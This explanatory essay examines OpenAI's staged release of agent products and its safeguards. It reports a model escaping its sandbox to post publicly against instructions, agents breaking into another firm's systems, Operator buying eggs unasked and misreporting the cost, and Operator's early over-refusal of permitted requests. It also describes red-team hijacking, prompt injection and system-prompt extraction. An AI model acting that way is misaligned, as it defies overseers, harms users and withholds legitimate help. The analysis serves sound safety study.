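# OpenAI's iterative deployment of agent products as a safety method

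## What iterative deployment means and how OpenAI came to apply it to agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by acting on websites, files, programs or accounts. For example, an agent can book a flight by opening the airline's site, filling in the form and paying, whereas a chatbot would write a paragraph about flights. OpenAI began releasing agents in January 2025 with Operator, which uses a web browser on the user's behalf. Codex, which writes and runs code, and ChatGPT agent followed later that year.

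A chatbot's wrong answer does damage only if somebody acts on it, but an agent that sends a wrong payment or deletes the wrong folder has usually done the damage by the time the user finds out. Even noticing quickly may not help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work for very long periods without supervision. In one internal test, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the rules of the public contest it was working on called for a post on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the closed environment that was supposed to keep it offline, then posted to GitHub. The post revealed only a trick for training small language models in fewer steps. OpenAI closed it quickly but could not undo the leak, because other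 contestants had already read the post, and six later record entries cite it.

OpenAI relies heavily on iterative deployment to make agents safe, which means releasing a system in stages, learning from its use, and changing the system or its safeguards before widening access. The practice developed around models that only produced text. It is much less clear whether it also works for systems that spend money and delete files, and whether lessons from one generation of agents hold for the next.

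### Terms

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A known side effect is reward hacking, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes as completing tasks in risky, unintended ways that earn a higher reward. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. Prompt injection is text planted in a web page, email or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a hotel review might contain a line telling any agent that reads it to forward the user's inbox.

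A system card is the report OpenAI publishes with a model or product on its risks, tests and safeguards. In the card for GPT-4, released in March 2023, OpenAI described the release as a balance between limiting risk, enabling good uses and "learning from deployment".

Recall and precision measure how well a safeguard decides when to step in. Recall is the share of cases needing intervention in which the safeguard intervenes, and precision is the share of its interventions that were right. If an agent takes a million actions, a thousand of them dangerous, a safeguard that judges 95% of the dangerous ones and 95% of the harmless ones correctly will stop 950 dangerous actions, a recall of 95%. It will also stop 49,950 harmless actions, so its precision will be below 2%, and a user who has to deal with all those interruptions may stop reading them. If the safeguard judged 99.9% of each group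 correctly, its precision would rise to 50%. OpenAI met a version of this problem in August 2019, when it studied software for detecting machine-written text. It judged that a usable detector would probably need an accuracy of at least 99.9%, while existing methods reached the low to mid-90s.

### The loop and its purposes

In iterative deployment, OpenAI limits access to a new system, observes what the system does, fixes what goes wrong, tests the fix, and widens access. Wider use brings new failures, and OpenAI repeats the process.

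OpenAI's clearest account of one full cycle of iterative deployment concerns the same long-running model. At first only OpenAI's staff used it, under monitoring, an arrangement known as internal deployment. They saw it do things that the existing tests had not caught, and the company paused access. It then trained the model to keep following its instructions through long sessions and built a monitor that reviews the whole session so far and can halt it. OpenAI also turned the failures into new tests, known as incident-derived evaluations, and replayed a small set of earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards switched on. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions and that the ones they missed were of low severity, but it gives no figures. OpenAI then restored the limited access its staff had before, rather than releasing the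 model more widely.

The loop depends on the developer being able to see what the system is doing and to withdraw it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do both. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it can't monitor or withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

OpenAI gives three safety reasons for iterative deployment. First, real use reveals failures that tests miss. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", since it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. Second, gradual release gives society time to adjust. Third, the company uses what it learns to improve safeguards for the next system. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI also listed putting the benefits of AI into people's hands, which may be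 an excellent reason to release a product but is not evidence that the product is safe.

These reasons can support different decisions. Giving society time to adapt requires slow steps, which would be useful even if the developer learned nothing from them. To find failures, the developer needs realistic use, which for agents involves real accounts and real money. A trial on a mock web shop puts nobody's savings at risk, but it may teach the developer little about the shops people actually visit.

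### From GPT-2 to agents

OpenAI's iterative deployment goes back to GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and release a much smaller one. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading news, impersonation and spam. In May it announced a "staged release", the gradual release of a family of models over time, so that people could assess each one and discuss its consequences before the next. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

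Between the stages, OpenAI worked with four research organisations that studied the models, including the unreleased one. In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could still change its plan, but neither did. In a Cornell University survey of how credible people found the models' writing, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next size down scored 6.72. OpenAI took that small difference as a reason to release the full model. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute had shown that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not be aware of all threats.

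The staged release of GPT-2 followed only part of this cycle. OpenAI limited access, observed the results and then widened access, but it could fix little because the weights it published at each stage could not be recalled. It could withhold only the next larger model, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 on their own.

That changed in June 2020, when the company opened an interface that let developers use its next model, GPT-3, while the model stayed on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI could now monitor how developers used the model and cut off their access. After about two years, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most, and that it could not have learned this without real deployment. This is the best early evidence for the method, because a laboratory test would miss this kind of finding, but it is also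 OpenAI's assessment of its own product.

The demand for ChatGPT also surprised OpenAI, which launched it in November 2022 as a "research preview", the company's name for an early release that it presents as a way to gather experience. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company had to pay about 200 testers to use the system before launch. He did not expect much public demand. After the launch, demand broke one system after another, including the login page. None of this was a safety failure, but it shows how poorly a small paid trial can predict what happens when anyone can use the product.

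By April 2023, OpenAI had settled on releasing new systems "cautiously and gradually" to "a steadily broadening group of people" and improving them as it learned. It had spent more than six months on GPT-4 before releasing it, and said later systems might need longer.

OpenAI's statement of March 2025 gave a theory behind the practice. The company wrote that it had once pictured artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any mental task as well as a person, as a single moment when AI would jump from toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous in this sense, which critics dispute, today's system resembles tomorrow's, and the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI cautioned that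 lessons from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive for future systems and training paradigms", a caveat that matters a good deal for agents.

Operator had been out for some weeks by then, but the idea behind it was much older. Brockman told Stratechery that in 2015, before OpenAI had properly started, its founders already imagined training an AI on screen pixels, keyboard and mouse so that it could do any task a person does at a computer. An AI without that ability needs a purpose-built connector for each piece of software and can't use software that lacks one. That limit is an accidental protection, and it disappears when an agent can work a screen. Limiting access to a chatbot, the first step of the loop, means deciding who may use it, but with an agent the company also has to decide what the agent may access.

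### Brundage's objection

Within days, the March 2025 statement was publicly criticized by Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement. He praised most of the document but, according to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, objected to a passage that presented GPT-2 as an example of the old way of thinking, in which the company treated a weak system with outsized caution because it was practising for a sudden AGI. Brundage replied that no part of the GPT-2 decision had rested on AGI arriving suddenly. OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, which he considered iterative deployment already. He also thought the retelling was meant to set up a burden of proof that requires people who fear harm to have "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before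 anyone acts, and "otherwise, just keep shipping".

He is mostly right about the history. OpenAI's February 2019 announcement of GPT-2 is about fake news, impersonation and spam, and doesn't mention a leap to AGI. Kreps and McCain, outside researchers who had studied GPT-2 as OpenAI's partners, later welcomed the delay because it left time to monitor use and put safeguards in place. But OpenAI seems to have arrived at the plan for a staged release along the way. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review reported in 2019 that it "revised its stance" in May, moving from withholding the model to releasing it in stages. OpenAI's claim about how it once pictured AGI also has some support, since Brockman said in 2026 that "at the beginning" the company had expected a point in time that everyone would recognise. But OpenAI could have held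 that view and still withheld GPT-2 because it was worried about spam.

The charge about the burden of proof is harder to settle from the text. In 2023 OpenAI described gradual release to a growing group as its practice. In 2025 it wrote that it "may" restrict future models to trusted users or constrained settings if their risks outweigh their benefits. On paper, at least, a routine precaution had become an exceptional one, which fits Brundage's reading. But OpenAI also wrote in the 2025 document that "The best time to act is before risks fully materialize", which counts against the claim that it would wait for overwhelming evidence.

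OpenAI did not respond when Nolan asked for comment, and no public reply to Brundage has come to light. OpenAI does seem to have softened the GPT-2 passage, though it is unknown whether Brundage was the reason. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a harsher version, with caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of the systems. In the version Fortune printed on 7 March, two days after Brundage's post, the caution is "outsized" and safety lessons come from it.

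OpenAI has since taken back some of the burden by starting the loop well before a model reaches customers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, OpenAI wrote that a model must pass one safety review before staff can use it and another before it is released to the public. The company said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour (behaviour in line with what people intend) throughout training. It also said it was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards.

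### What would count as success

Iterative deployment works as a safety method if it finds failures while few people have the system or while the system can affect little, and if those failures do not recur. The harm must be small and, especially with agents, reversible. The failures must also be ones that a reasonable test before release would have missed, since otherwise the release was just late testing that put users at risk.

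The hardest part is showing that a failure will not come back. A patch or a blocked command stops one instance. To know whether the next model, which is trained differently and more capable, still avoids failures of that kind, a developer has to run the same test on both models.

In July 2025 a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, attacked the released version of ChatGPT agent, which it had also had early access to. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two security holes that at first looked useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, the attack could have let someone control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where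 the user had logged in.

The vulnerabilities did little harm because the people who found them were on the company's side. They were not found especially early, since the product was already out. Skilled attackers found them by testing the live product, and observing ordinary customers would not have been the same kind of test. The case therefore supports continued expert testing after release more than it supports release itself.

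An absence of observed misuse is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI saw no strong sign of misuse of GPT-2 in 2019, which could mean that the model was harmless, that the caution worked, or that misuse went unseen. It therefore matters whether iterative deployment ever leads OpenAI to refuse to widen access. thezvi wrote that iterative deployment can be great "if and only if you use it in part to ..." By that standard, the pause in internal access in 2026 and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra count in the method's favour, although both also mean that earlier rounds of deployment had left something unsolved.

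## How access and permissions were widened in steps

OpenAI can widen an agent's release by giving it to more people or by giving it access to more things, such as websites, files and accounts. Giving the same agent to ten times as many people should cause roughly ten times as many mishaps, mostly of kinds OpenAI has already seen. Connecting an offline agent to the internet makes new kinds of harm possible, such as sending a company's private code to a stranger. Since January 2025, OpenAI has expanded both the number of users and what its agents can access, sometimes in the same release.

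| Release | First users | What the agent could reach | What OpenAI switched off or limited | What it allowed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, 23 January 2025 | A small group | Websites, through its own browser | Bank transactions, stock trading, access for developers | Access for developers, by May 2025 |
| Codex, 16 May 2025 | Users of a research preview | A copy of the user's project, on OpenAI's servers | Internet access while the agent worked | Sites of the user's choice, by September 2025 |
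| Operator on the o3 model, 23 May 2025 | Existing Operator users | Websites, as before | Terminal and coding tools | A terminal, in ChatGPT agent |
| ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | Pro, Plus and Team subscribers, outside the European Economic Area and Switzerland | Websites, connected apps, a terminal | Memory, most network access from the terminal, bank transfers | Memory and wider network access, in dots |
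| GPT-5-Codex, 15 September 2025 | Codex users, in the cloud or on their own computers | The user's project, plus any sites the user allows | Network access and edits outside the project, by default | Same defaults for GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 |
| Dots, 29 September 2026 | Pro and Business Premium subscribers, with some regions excluded | A cloud computer, a browser, connected apps | Sending, editing and browsing during unprompted research | Access for Plus subscribers |

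### Operator's small first group

OpenAI reportedly released Operator later than planned. The Information, a technology news site, attributed the delay to worries about prompt injection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024). Any long delay probably came before mid-November 2024, when Bloomberg's sources already expected a January launch. If the report is right, OpenAI held an agent back because of a known weakness, but then released it when nobody had a reliable defence. OpenAI also had a reputation to protect, as Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, had criticised Anthropic for releasing a similar agent without proper safeguards and said OpenAI would have faced "tons of hate" for doing the same.

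Bloomberg's sources had also expected developers to get access through an API at launch, but OpenAI held that back. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explained that the API would allow control of entire computers rather than just a browser, which would give attackers new ways to attack. Developers had access to the API by May.

The same card contains OpenAI's best argument for starting with a small group. Before launch, OpenAI asked outside testers in twenty countries to attack Operator. Because the agent worked on the live internet, OpenAI told them to avoid anything that could cause real harm, and some built mock websites and mailboxes to attack instead. OpenAI conceded that their findings might therefore miss the worst real-world risks. It also expected the first users to bring tasks it had not foreseen, the agent to make new kinds of mistakes, and attackers to invent new prompt injections.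 It planned to release Operator to a limited group, watch closely how they used it, and strengthen the safeguards, then "slowly roll this out to our broader user base" as it learned more.

This is a sensible reason for a research preview, but OpenAI didn't say what it had to learn before widening access. It didn't specify a number of users, a length of time or an acceptable rate of mistakes, so nobody outside the company could tell when the preview had achieved its purpose.

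OpenAI's next change to Operator was easier to assess because OpenAI kept the same product and safeguards and published results from the same tests before and after. On 23 May 2025 it replaced the underlying model with one based on o3, a newer model that was better at reasoning. The new model could write code, but OpenAI gave it no terminal, the text window in which programmers run commands, and developers stayed on the older model. OpenAI had deliberately made the first Operator quick to refuse, and in one set of tests it turned down 30% of requests it should have accepted. The o3 version was less restrictive and turned down only 13%, OpenAI (2025) reported. It also refused every request in the tests for illicit activities and prohibited financial dealings, up from 97%, and did slightly better at asking for confirmation and resisting prompt injection.

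### Codex and the internet

When OpenAI launched Codex in May 2025, the agent had no internet access while it worked. For each task, OpenAI created a container, a sandbox on its servers, which went online to download the user's project and the outside code it needed. OpenAI then cut the connection and handed control to the agent, which could read and edit the files, run commands and test its work. At the end, the user received a log of what the agent had done and a list of proposed changes to check before accepting them.

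OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) lists four risks, and the company relied on blocking the agent's internet access to address three of them. A malicious user couldn't direct the agent to attack a website, the agent couldn't wipe a remote database by mistake, and an attacker couldn't plant instructions on a web page for it to read. The fourth risk, that the agent would claim to have finished work it had not done, was unrelated to internet access. Attackers could still hide instructions in the project or in the outside code it used, but an agent that followed them had no way to send the user's code to the attacker. This protection worked even if the model was easily fooled, because it didn't depend on the model's judgment.

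The rule also made Codex less useful. If a user forgot to include a piece of outside code during setup, the agent could not fetch it and might be unable to test its own work. Users asked for a way around this, and by 15 September 2025 OpenAI was letting them choose, for each project, whether to give the agent no internet access, access to specific sites, or access to the whole internet. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) says users told the company that they "understand these risks and want the flexibility" to decide. The risks it lists are prompt injection, leaked passwords or keys, and the use of code whose licence restricts copying.

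A user could write an allowlist, which blocks every site not on it, or a denylist, which permits every site not on it. Forgetting a site is riskier with a denylist, because the agent can still reach that site and may leak the user's code to it, while with an allowlist the omission is only inconvenient. OpenAI advised users to keep to trusted sites and to "safe HTTP methods", which generally fetch data without changing anything on the server. A fetch request can still leak a secret if the agent includes the secret in the page's address, so users also need to choose sites carefully.

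Codex can also run on the user's own computer, where a mistake could destroy files unrelated to the task. By default, OpenAI therefore runs the agent's commands in a local sandbox, where they have no network access and can change files only in the current project. Operating system features, such as Seatbelt on a Mac or seccomp and Landlock on Linux, enforce these limits even if the model tries to break them. OpenAI describes the file rule as a limit on editing, not reading, so the network block may also be what keeps the user's other files private.

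When a command fails inside the local sandbox, the user can approve running it outside with full access. For example, a command that needs to download a single file will fail, and the user can then let it run with no sandbox at all. The sandbox's protection in practice therefore depends partly on how carefully people read what they approve.

### Demand or evidence?

OpenAI described opening Codex's network access as part of its "commitment to iterative deployment" in September 2025, and used almost the same words in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The sequence fits that description, since OpenAI restricted the agent, listened to its users, and then relaxed the restriction. It relaxed the restriction before Codex left its research preview, which happened at the company's developer conference in autumn 2025, according to tianpan.co's *OpenAI Dev Day 2025* (2025).

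But OpenAI reported learning that users wanted internet access, which it could have predicted before launch. Users would have wanted access whether or not it was safe. When OpenAI explained why it was letting Codex go online, it named no condition that Codex had to meet first, and no finding from the offline months that made access safer.

The published test results don't provide the missing evidence either. In May, the first Codex model ignored 98% of the prompt injections in a test that OpenAI had built for Codex. In September, GPT-5-Codex also scored 98%. OpenAI acknowledged that network access and web search had given attackers more places to plant instructions. The test included tricks much simpler than a determined attempt to steal code, such as getting the agent to write "HACKED!" as its final answer. OpenAI may have had better evidence that it did not publish, but in the published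 results, the model's resistance to attack stayed the same while OpenAI removed a protection that had worked regardless of the model's judgment.

The GPT-5.3-Codex system card shows that OpenAI can set conditions in advance. It defines a "High" level of cybersecurity capability, at which a model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI set thresholds on three tests, covering professional hacking puzzles, known types of flaws in web applications, and complete attacks on a simulated network. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short because it was not consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI treated it as High and switched on extra safeguards, even though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

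OpenAI uses these thresholds to decide when to add safeguards, but they do not set conditions for removing a restriction. It first gave Codex users a choice over network access with models it judged to be below High, and it kept that choice as the models became much better at hacking. It added more safeguards in February 2026, mainly to stop people from using the model for attacks. OpenAI did not say that it had reconsidered whether a more capable model should come with the same network settings.

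### What became of ChatGPT agent's restrictions

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it expanded both who could use the agent and what the agent could access on the same day. The agent had a visual browser like Operator's, a faster text-only browser, a terminal, and connectors (links to services such as Gmail and Google Drive). According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), subscribers to Pro, the top individual plan, got it by the end of the launch day. Plus and Team subscribers followed within days, and companies and universities within weeks. Pro subscribers could send it 400 messages a month, and other paying users 40. These caps limited how much each person could use the agent, but not what could go wrong in a single task.

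OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened Operator's controls but that the new agent's "overall risk profile is higher" because it had more tools and more users. The most specific lesson OpenAI reported from Operator was about usefulness. Many people had asked Operator to do research that suited deep research, another OpenAI product, so the company combined the two.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes several restrictions on the new agent. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory, which stores information about a user from past conversations, so that a prompt injection could not make the agent reveal it. It also limited the terminal to fetching images and certain datasets, such as official government statistics. Watch mode paused the agent on sensitive sites if the user stopped watching.

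OpenAI said that it "may revisit" each of these restrictions. It said the decision on watch mode would depend on its other safeguards and on what it learned from deployment, but it gave no basis for deciding on memory or the terminal. OpenAI was honest with users that the restrictions are temporary, but it committed itself to very little. Lifting a restriction after a week of complaints would be as consistent with what it wrote as lifting one after a year without a successful attack.

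This launch might have gone differently if OpenAI had publicly promised not to widen access while a new agent did worse than the old one on an existing safety test. OpenAI tested whether its agents refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts. Operator on o3 had refused 98% of them, but ChatGPT agent refused 89%. Under such a promise, OpenAI would have had to delay the launch, fix the problem or explain publicly why the result was acceptable. It might have had a good explanation. For instance, in OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent always asked for confirmation before completing a financial transaction.

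When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it said Operator's site would stay open for "a few more weeks", so the site probably closed in August 2025 or soon after. In October 2025 OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. It has since marked the ChatGPT agent launch post as outdated and directs readers to newer products. The most likely successor is ChatGPT Work, announced in July 2026 in OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). ChatGPT Work builds on Codex, acts across the user's apps and files, and can work on a project for hours.

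OpenAI did not apply its earlier restrictions on memory and network access to dots, the always-on agents it launched on 29 September 2026. A dot keeps its own memory, including information from connected apps, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. If the user disconnects an app, the dot gets no new information from it but keeps what it has already saved. At launch, users could not view or edit individual memories, although they could delete everything by resetting the dot. A dot also has a cloud computer with its own browser. OpenAI no longer limits the agent's network access to fetching images and approved datasets, though companies on the Enterprise plan can switch that access off.

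OpenAI's staff had been considering such features from the start. Isa Fulford, who worked on ChatGPT agent, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that memory would be very important for agents, and that they should eventually do things without being asked. Dots have both capabilities. It is reasonable to plan a feature and hold it back until it is safe, but because OpenAI already intended to add memory, its release is not in itself evidence that deployment had shown it to be safe.

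### How OpenAI staged the release of dots

OpenAI limited dots by subscription and by region. It first released them to Pro subscribers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to Business Premium subscribers wherever ChatGPT was available. It offered companies, universities and healthcare organisations a test version that was off unless an administrator switched it on. At launch, OpenAI had shared no plans for a broader release, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching*. It later extended dots to Plus subscribers, and Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* predicted that this would bring in millions more people.

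Selecting users by what they pay is convenient and keeps the first group smaller, but it's an odd way to choose people for a safety trial. Subscribers to the most expensive plan may well be more experienced with AI than later users, and may spot a strange action that others would miss. If so, a first month with few problems among Pro subscribers would be weaker evidence than it seems about what will happen on the cheaper plan.

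OpenAI also limited what dots can do, more strictly than it had with Codex. A dot can look for useful information before its user asks for anything. In this mode it can read connected sources and save private notes, but it can't message other people, change anything in connected apps or control a browser. Users can adjust many of a dot's permissions through their own rules, but Search Engine Journal reports that they can't override these limits. If a dot reads an email containing a planted instruction to forward the user's files during this unprompted research, it can't directly obey. But it could save the instruction in its notes and follow it during a later task, when it has more permissions.

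A dot's computer is also separate from the user's own. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots*, a dot can work on the user's machine only if the user explicitly allows it. OpenAI says in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) that users also define what dots may do on their own.

### Should users or fixed conditions decide?

There is a good case for letting users decide what an agent can reach. A hobbyist building a website and a bank maintaining its payment software face very different risks, so no single setting would suit both. Codex users can set internet access separately for each project. Strict rules can also backfire, since a programmer who can't let the agent download one file may run the command with full access instead. Fixed conditions for widening access also depend on a good test. Requiring Codex to ignore 95% of prompt injections before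 it could go online would have had no effect, because the first model already scored 98% on OpenAI's own test.

Users who choose an agent's network settings know only part of what they need to know. A programmer knows how valuable a project is but not how often the model will obey instructions on a hostile web page, which OpenAI is far better placed to measure. The choice may also harm people who had no say in it. If an attacker gets the agent to add a backdoor to a widely used program, everyone who installs the program is exposed.

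Fixed conditions would make OpenAI decide what counts as safe enough before customers press it for a feature. Outsiders could also check whether OpenAI had met them. For Codex, OpenAI could have asked independent experts to try to steal code from an agent with internet access, and promised to allow that access only if they succeeded in less than a stated share of attempts. This test would have been far more demanding than asking users whether they understood the risks.

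OpenAI could use published conditions to set the outer limit of what an agent may do and let users choose freely within it. Its rule for unprompted research by dots already works partly this way, since users can't loosen it. OpenAI would still need to say what evidence would lead it to change the rule.

In November 2026, OpenAI said that its safety reviews now include judging whether its protections are sufficient for both a model's capabilities and its access, and that a group of internal safety advisers may review the decision. It also says it now trains its most advanced models with no live internet access, a restriction similar to the one Codex began with. But Codex gained internet access after its public release, so reviews held only when a model was released to staff and then to the public would not have covered the change.

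## Asking the user to confirm before an action

An agent that shops for its user needs access to a checkout, so limiting its access won't stop it from buying the wrong thing. To catch mistakes like this, OpenAI relies mainly on confirmation, in which the agent asks the user to approve an action before taking it. If the agent has put the wrong shoes in the basket, the user can reject the purchase.

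Confirmation fails if the agent doesn't ask or if the user approves the action without noticing a mistake. In its system cards for Operator and ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reports how often the agents asked, but not how often users noticed mistakes.

### Which actions need approval

When OpenAI wrote its rules for Operator, it distinguished tasks, which are what the user wants done, from actions, which are the steps the agent takes to do them. It sorted both by how much harm they could cause to the user or others and how easily someone could reverse that harm. Buying shoes, for example, involves searching online, going to a shop's checkout page and paying. OpenAI requires approval for the payment because buying the wrong shoes leaves the user with a return to arrange, while searching for the wrong ones only wastes a minute.

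OpenAI trained Operator to ask before actions such as paying, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. It also trained Operator to refuse some tasks that the company judged too risky even with the user's approval, including stock trades, banking transactions and high-stakes decisions. In a test, Operator refused 94% of artificially generated requests for such tasks. Refusing protects users who would approve a bad trade without thinking, but it also stops Operator from helping users who know exactly which bill they want to pay.

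Operator's system prompt, the instructions that OpenAI gives the model at the start of a session, told the model to ask for confirmation "before the final step of any task with external side effects". It listed purchases, deletions, edits to data, appointments, messages, account changes and moving files. It also told the model not to ask before adding items to a cart or taking other intermediate steps. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, obtained a copy of the prompt days after the launch, and the programmer Simon Willison published extracts in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (2025).

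This rule spares users many interruptions. For a grocery order of twenty items, Operator should ask once at the end rather than for each item. But the user then has to find any mistake among the twenty items in a single check, when the job already looks finished.

The list of tasks to refuse in Operator's prompt covered violence, theft and fraud, but also alcohol, cigarettes, gambling and song lyrics. Willison guessed that OpenAI included lyrics because the music industry is quick to sue, which would mean that some of Operator's refusals protected OpenAI rather than the user.

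Operator asks for confirmation only if the model recognises that it is about to take a risky final step, whereas Codex's original block on internet access worked regardless of what the model decided. A model that can use a browser doesn't necessarily stop to ask. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, ran six agents on sixteen mock websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a box already ticked to share the user's data. Operator stopped to ask the user on five of the sites, and a similar agent from Anthropic stopped on four. The other four agents, general-purpose models fitted with browser controls, had no such safeguard. One of them, based on GPT-4o, agreed to personalised advertising on the user's behalf because it wrongly concluded that it couldn't complete a subscription otherwise.

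### Errors without safeguards

Before adding safeguards, OpenAI measured how often the model made mistakes. It tested the model on 100 prompts similar to the requests it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes.

The other five were possibly severe or to some degree irreversible. The model sent an email to the wrong recipient, ordered the wrong item from a food delivery service, and set the user's medication reminder for the wrong date. In two more cases, it wrongly removed email labels in bulk. The medication error is probably the most dangerous of the five, because a user who relies on the reminder may not discover the mistake until after missing a dose.

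A hundred tasks is a small sample. With 13 errors observed, the 95% interval for the true rate is roughly 8 to 21 errors per 100 tasks, and for serious errors it is about 2 to 11. These intervals account only for chance. OpenAI also had to guess what people would use Operator for, and a different mix of tasks could produce a different rate. Even the low end would matter in a popular product, since two serious errors per 100 tasks would mean 20,000 in a million.

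### How often the agents asked

After training Operator to ask for confirmation, OpenAI tested it on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have.

The 92% recall is hard to judge because OpenAI did not publish the precision of these confirmations. An agent could achieve perfect recall by asking before every click.

An average over 20 categories also doesn't show which confirmations the agent skipped. Sending a payment without asking may cause harm that moving a file usually would not. OpenAI addressed this in its July 2025 tests of ChatGPT agent by reporting critical actions separately. The agent's overall recall was 91.0%, about the same as Operator's, although OpenAI said limitations of the test made this figure an underestimate. Recall for critical actions was nearly perfect. The agent asked every time before completing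 a financial transaction or changing permissions, such as who can open a document, and 99.9% of the time before sending a high-stakes message.

This result is much more useful than the overall average because it covers the actions for which failing to ask is most harmful. But OpenAI doesn't say how many cases it tested in each group, and a perfect score on fifty cases would be much weaker evidence than one on five thousand.

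In a related test, OpenAI manually ran ChatGPT agent on eight tasks with a high risk of accidentally revealing private data, and reported that the agent passed all eight. This sample is too small to rule out frequent failures, since an agent that failed a quarter of such tasks would still pass eight in a row about one time in ten.

### From asking to preventing harm

OpenAI wrote in the Operator system card that confirmations had reduced the risk from model mistakes by "approximately 90%". It didn't explain how it arrived at this figure.

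A simple calculation shows what the claim requires. Suppose that an agent without safeguards makes 5 serious errors per 100 tasks, as in OpenAI's test. Let *r* be the agent's recall, and let *c* be the chance that a user who is asked to approve a mistaken action spots the mistake and stops it. Confirmation then prevents a share *rc* of the errors, and the number left per 100 tasks is

5(1 − *rc*).

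If the agent asks for confirmation before 92% of serious errors and users catch every error they are asked about, 0.4 out of 5 serious errors remain. If users catch only half, 2.7 remain, so confirmation has prevented fewer than half of the errors. To prevent 90%, users must catch about 98% of the errors they are asked about.

OpenAI may have assumed that users notice everything. The reduction would then equal the recall, 92%, which could fairly be rounded to "approximately 90%". Or it may have rerun some tasks with confirmations switched on and counted the errors that came with a question. Both methods would measure only whether the user had a chance to intervene, but the claim about risk suggests more than that.

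By this formula, once an agent asks for confirmation most of the time, improving recall further reduces errors less than getting users to notice more mistakes. If users notice half of the mistakes, raising recall from 92% to 100% only reduces the remaining errors from 2.7 to 2.5. If recall stays at 92% but users notice three-quarters of the mistakes, the number falls to about 1.6.

The calculation may be too favorable to Operator because it assumes that the agent is as likely to ask before a mistaken action as before a correct one. An agent that has misunderstood its task may also misjudge whether it needs approval.

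### The egg purchase

Something like this seems to have happened about two weeks after Operator's launch. In *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), Washington Post technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler described asking Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged in to grocery delivery services so that it could search them. His credit cards were saved in those accounts, so he had also given the agent the means to pay, without thinking about it.

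Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a minimum order of $20. Fowler told the agent that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator then switched to Instacart, a different delivery service, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and delivery, tip and fees brought the total to $31.43. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, dates the purchase to 7 February 2025.

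Fowler had asked Operator only to search, but it made a purchase without asking him to approve the payment. It then reported the wrong total, $19.68. Fowler thought Instacart's checkout page had probably hidden some of the fees.

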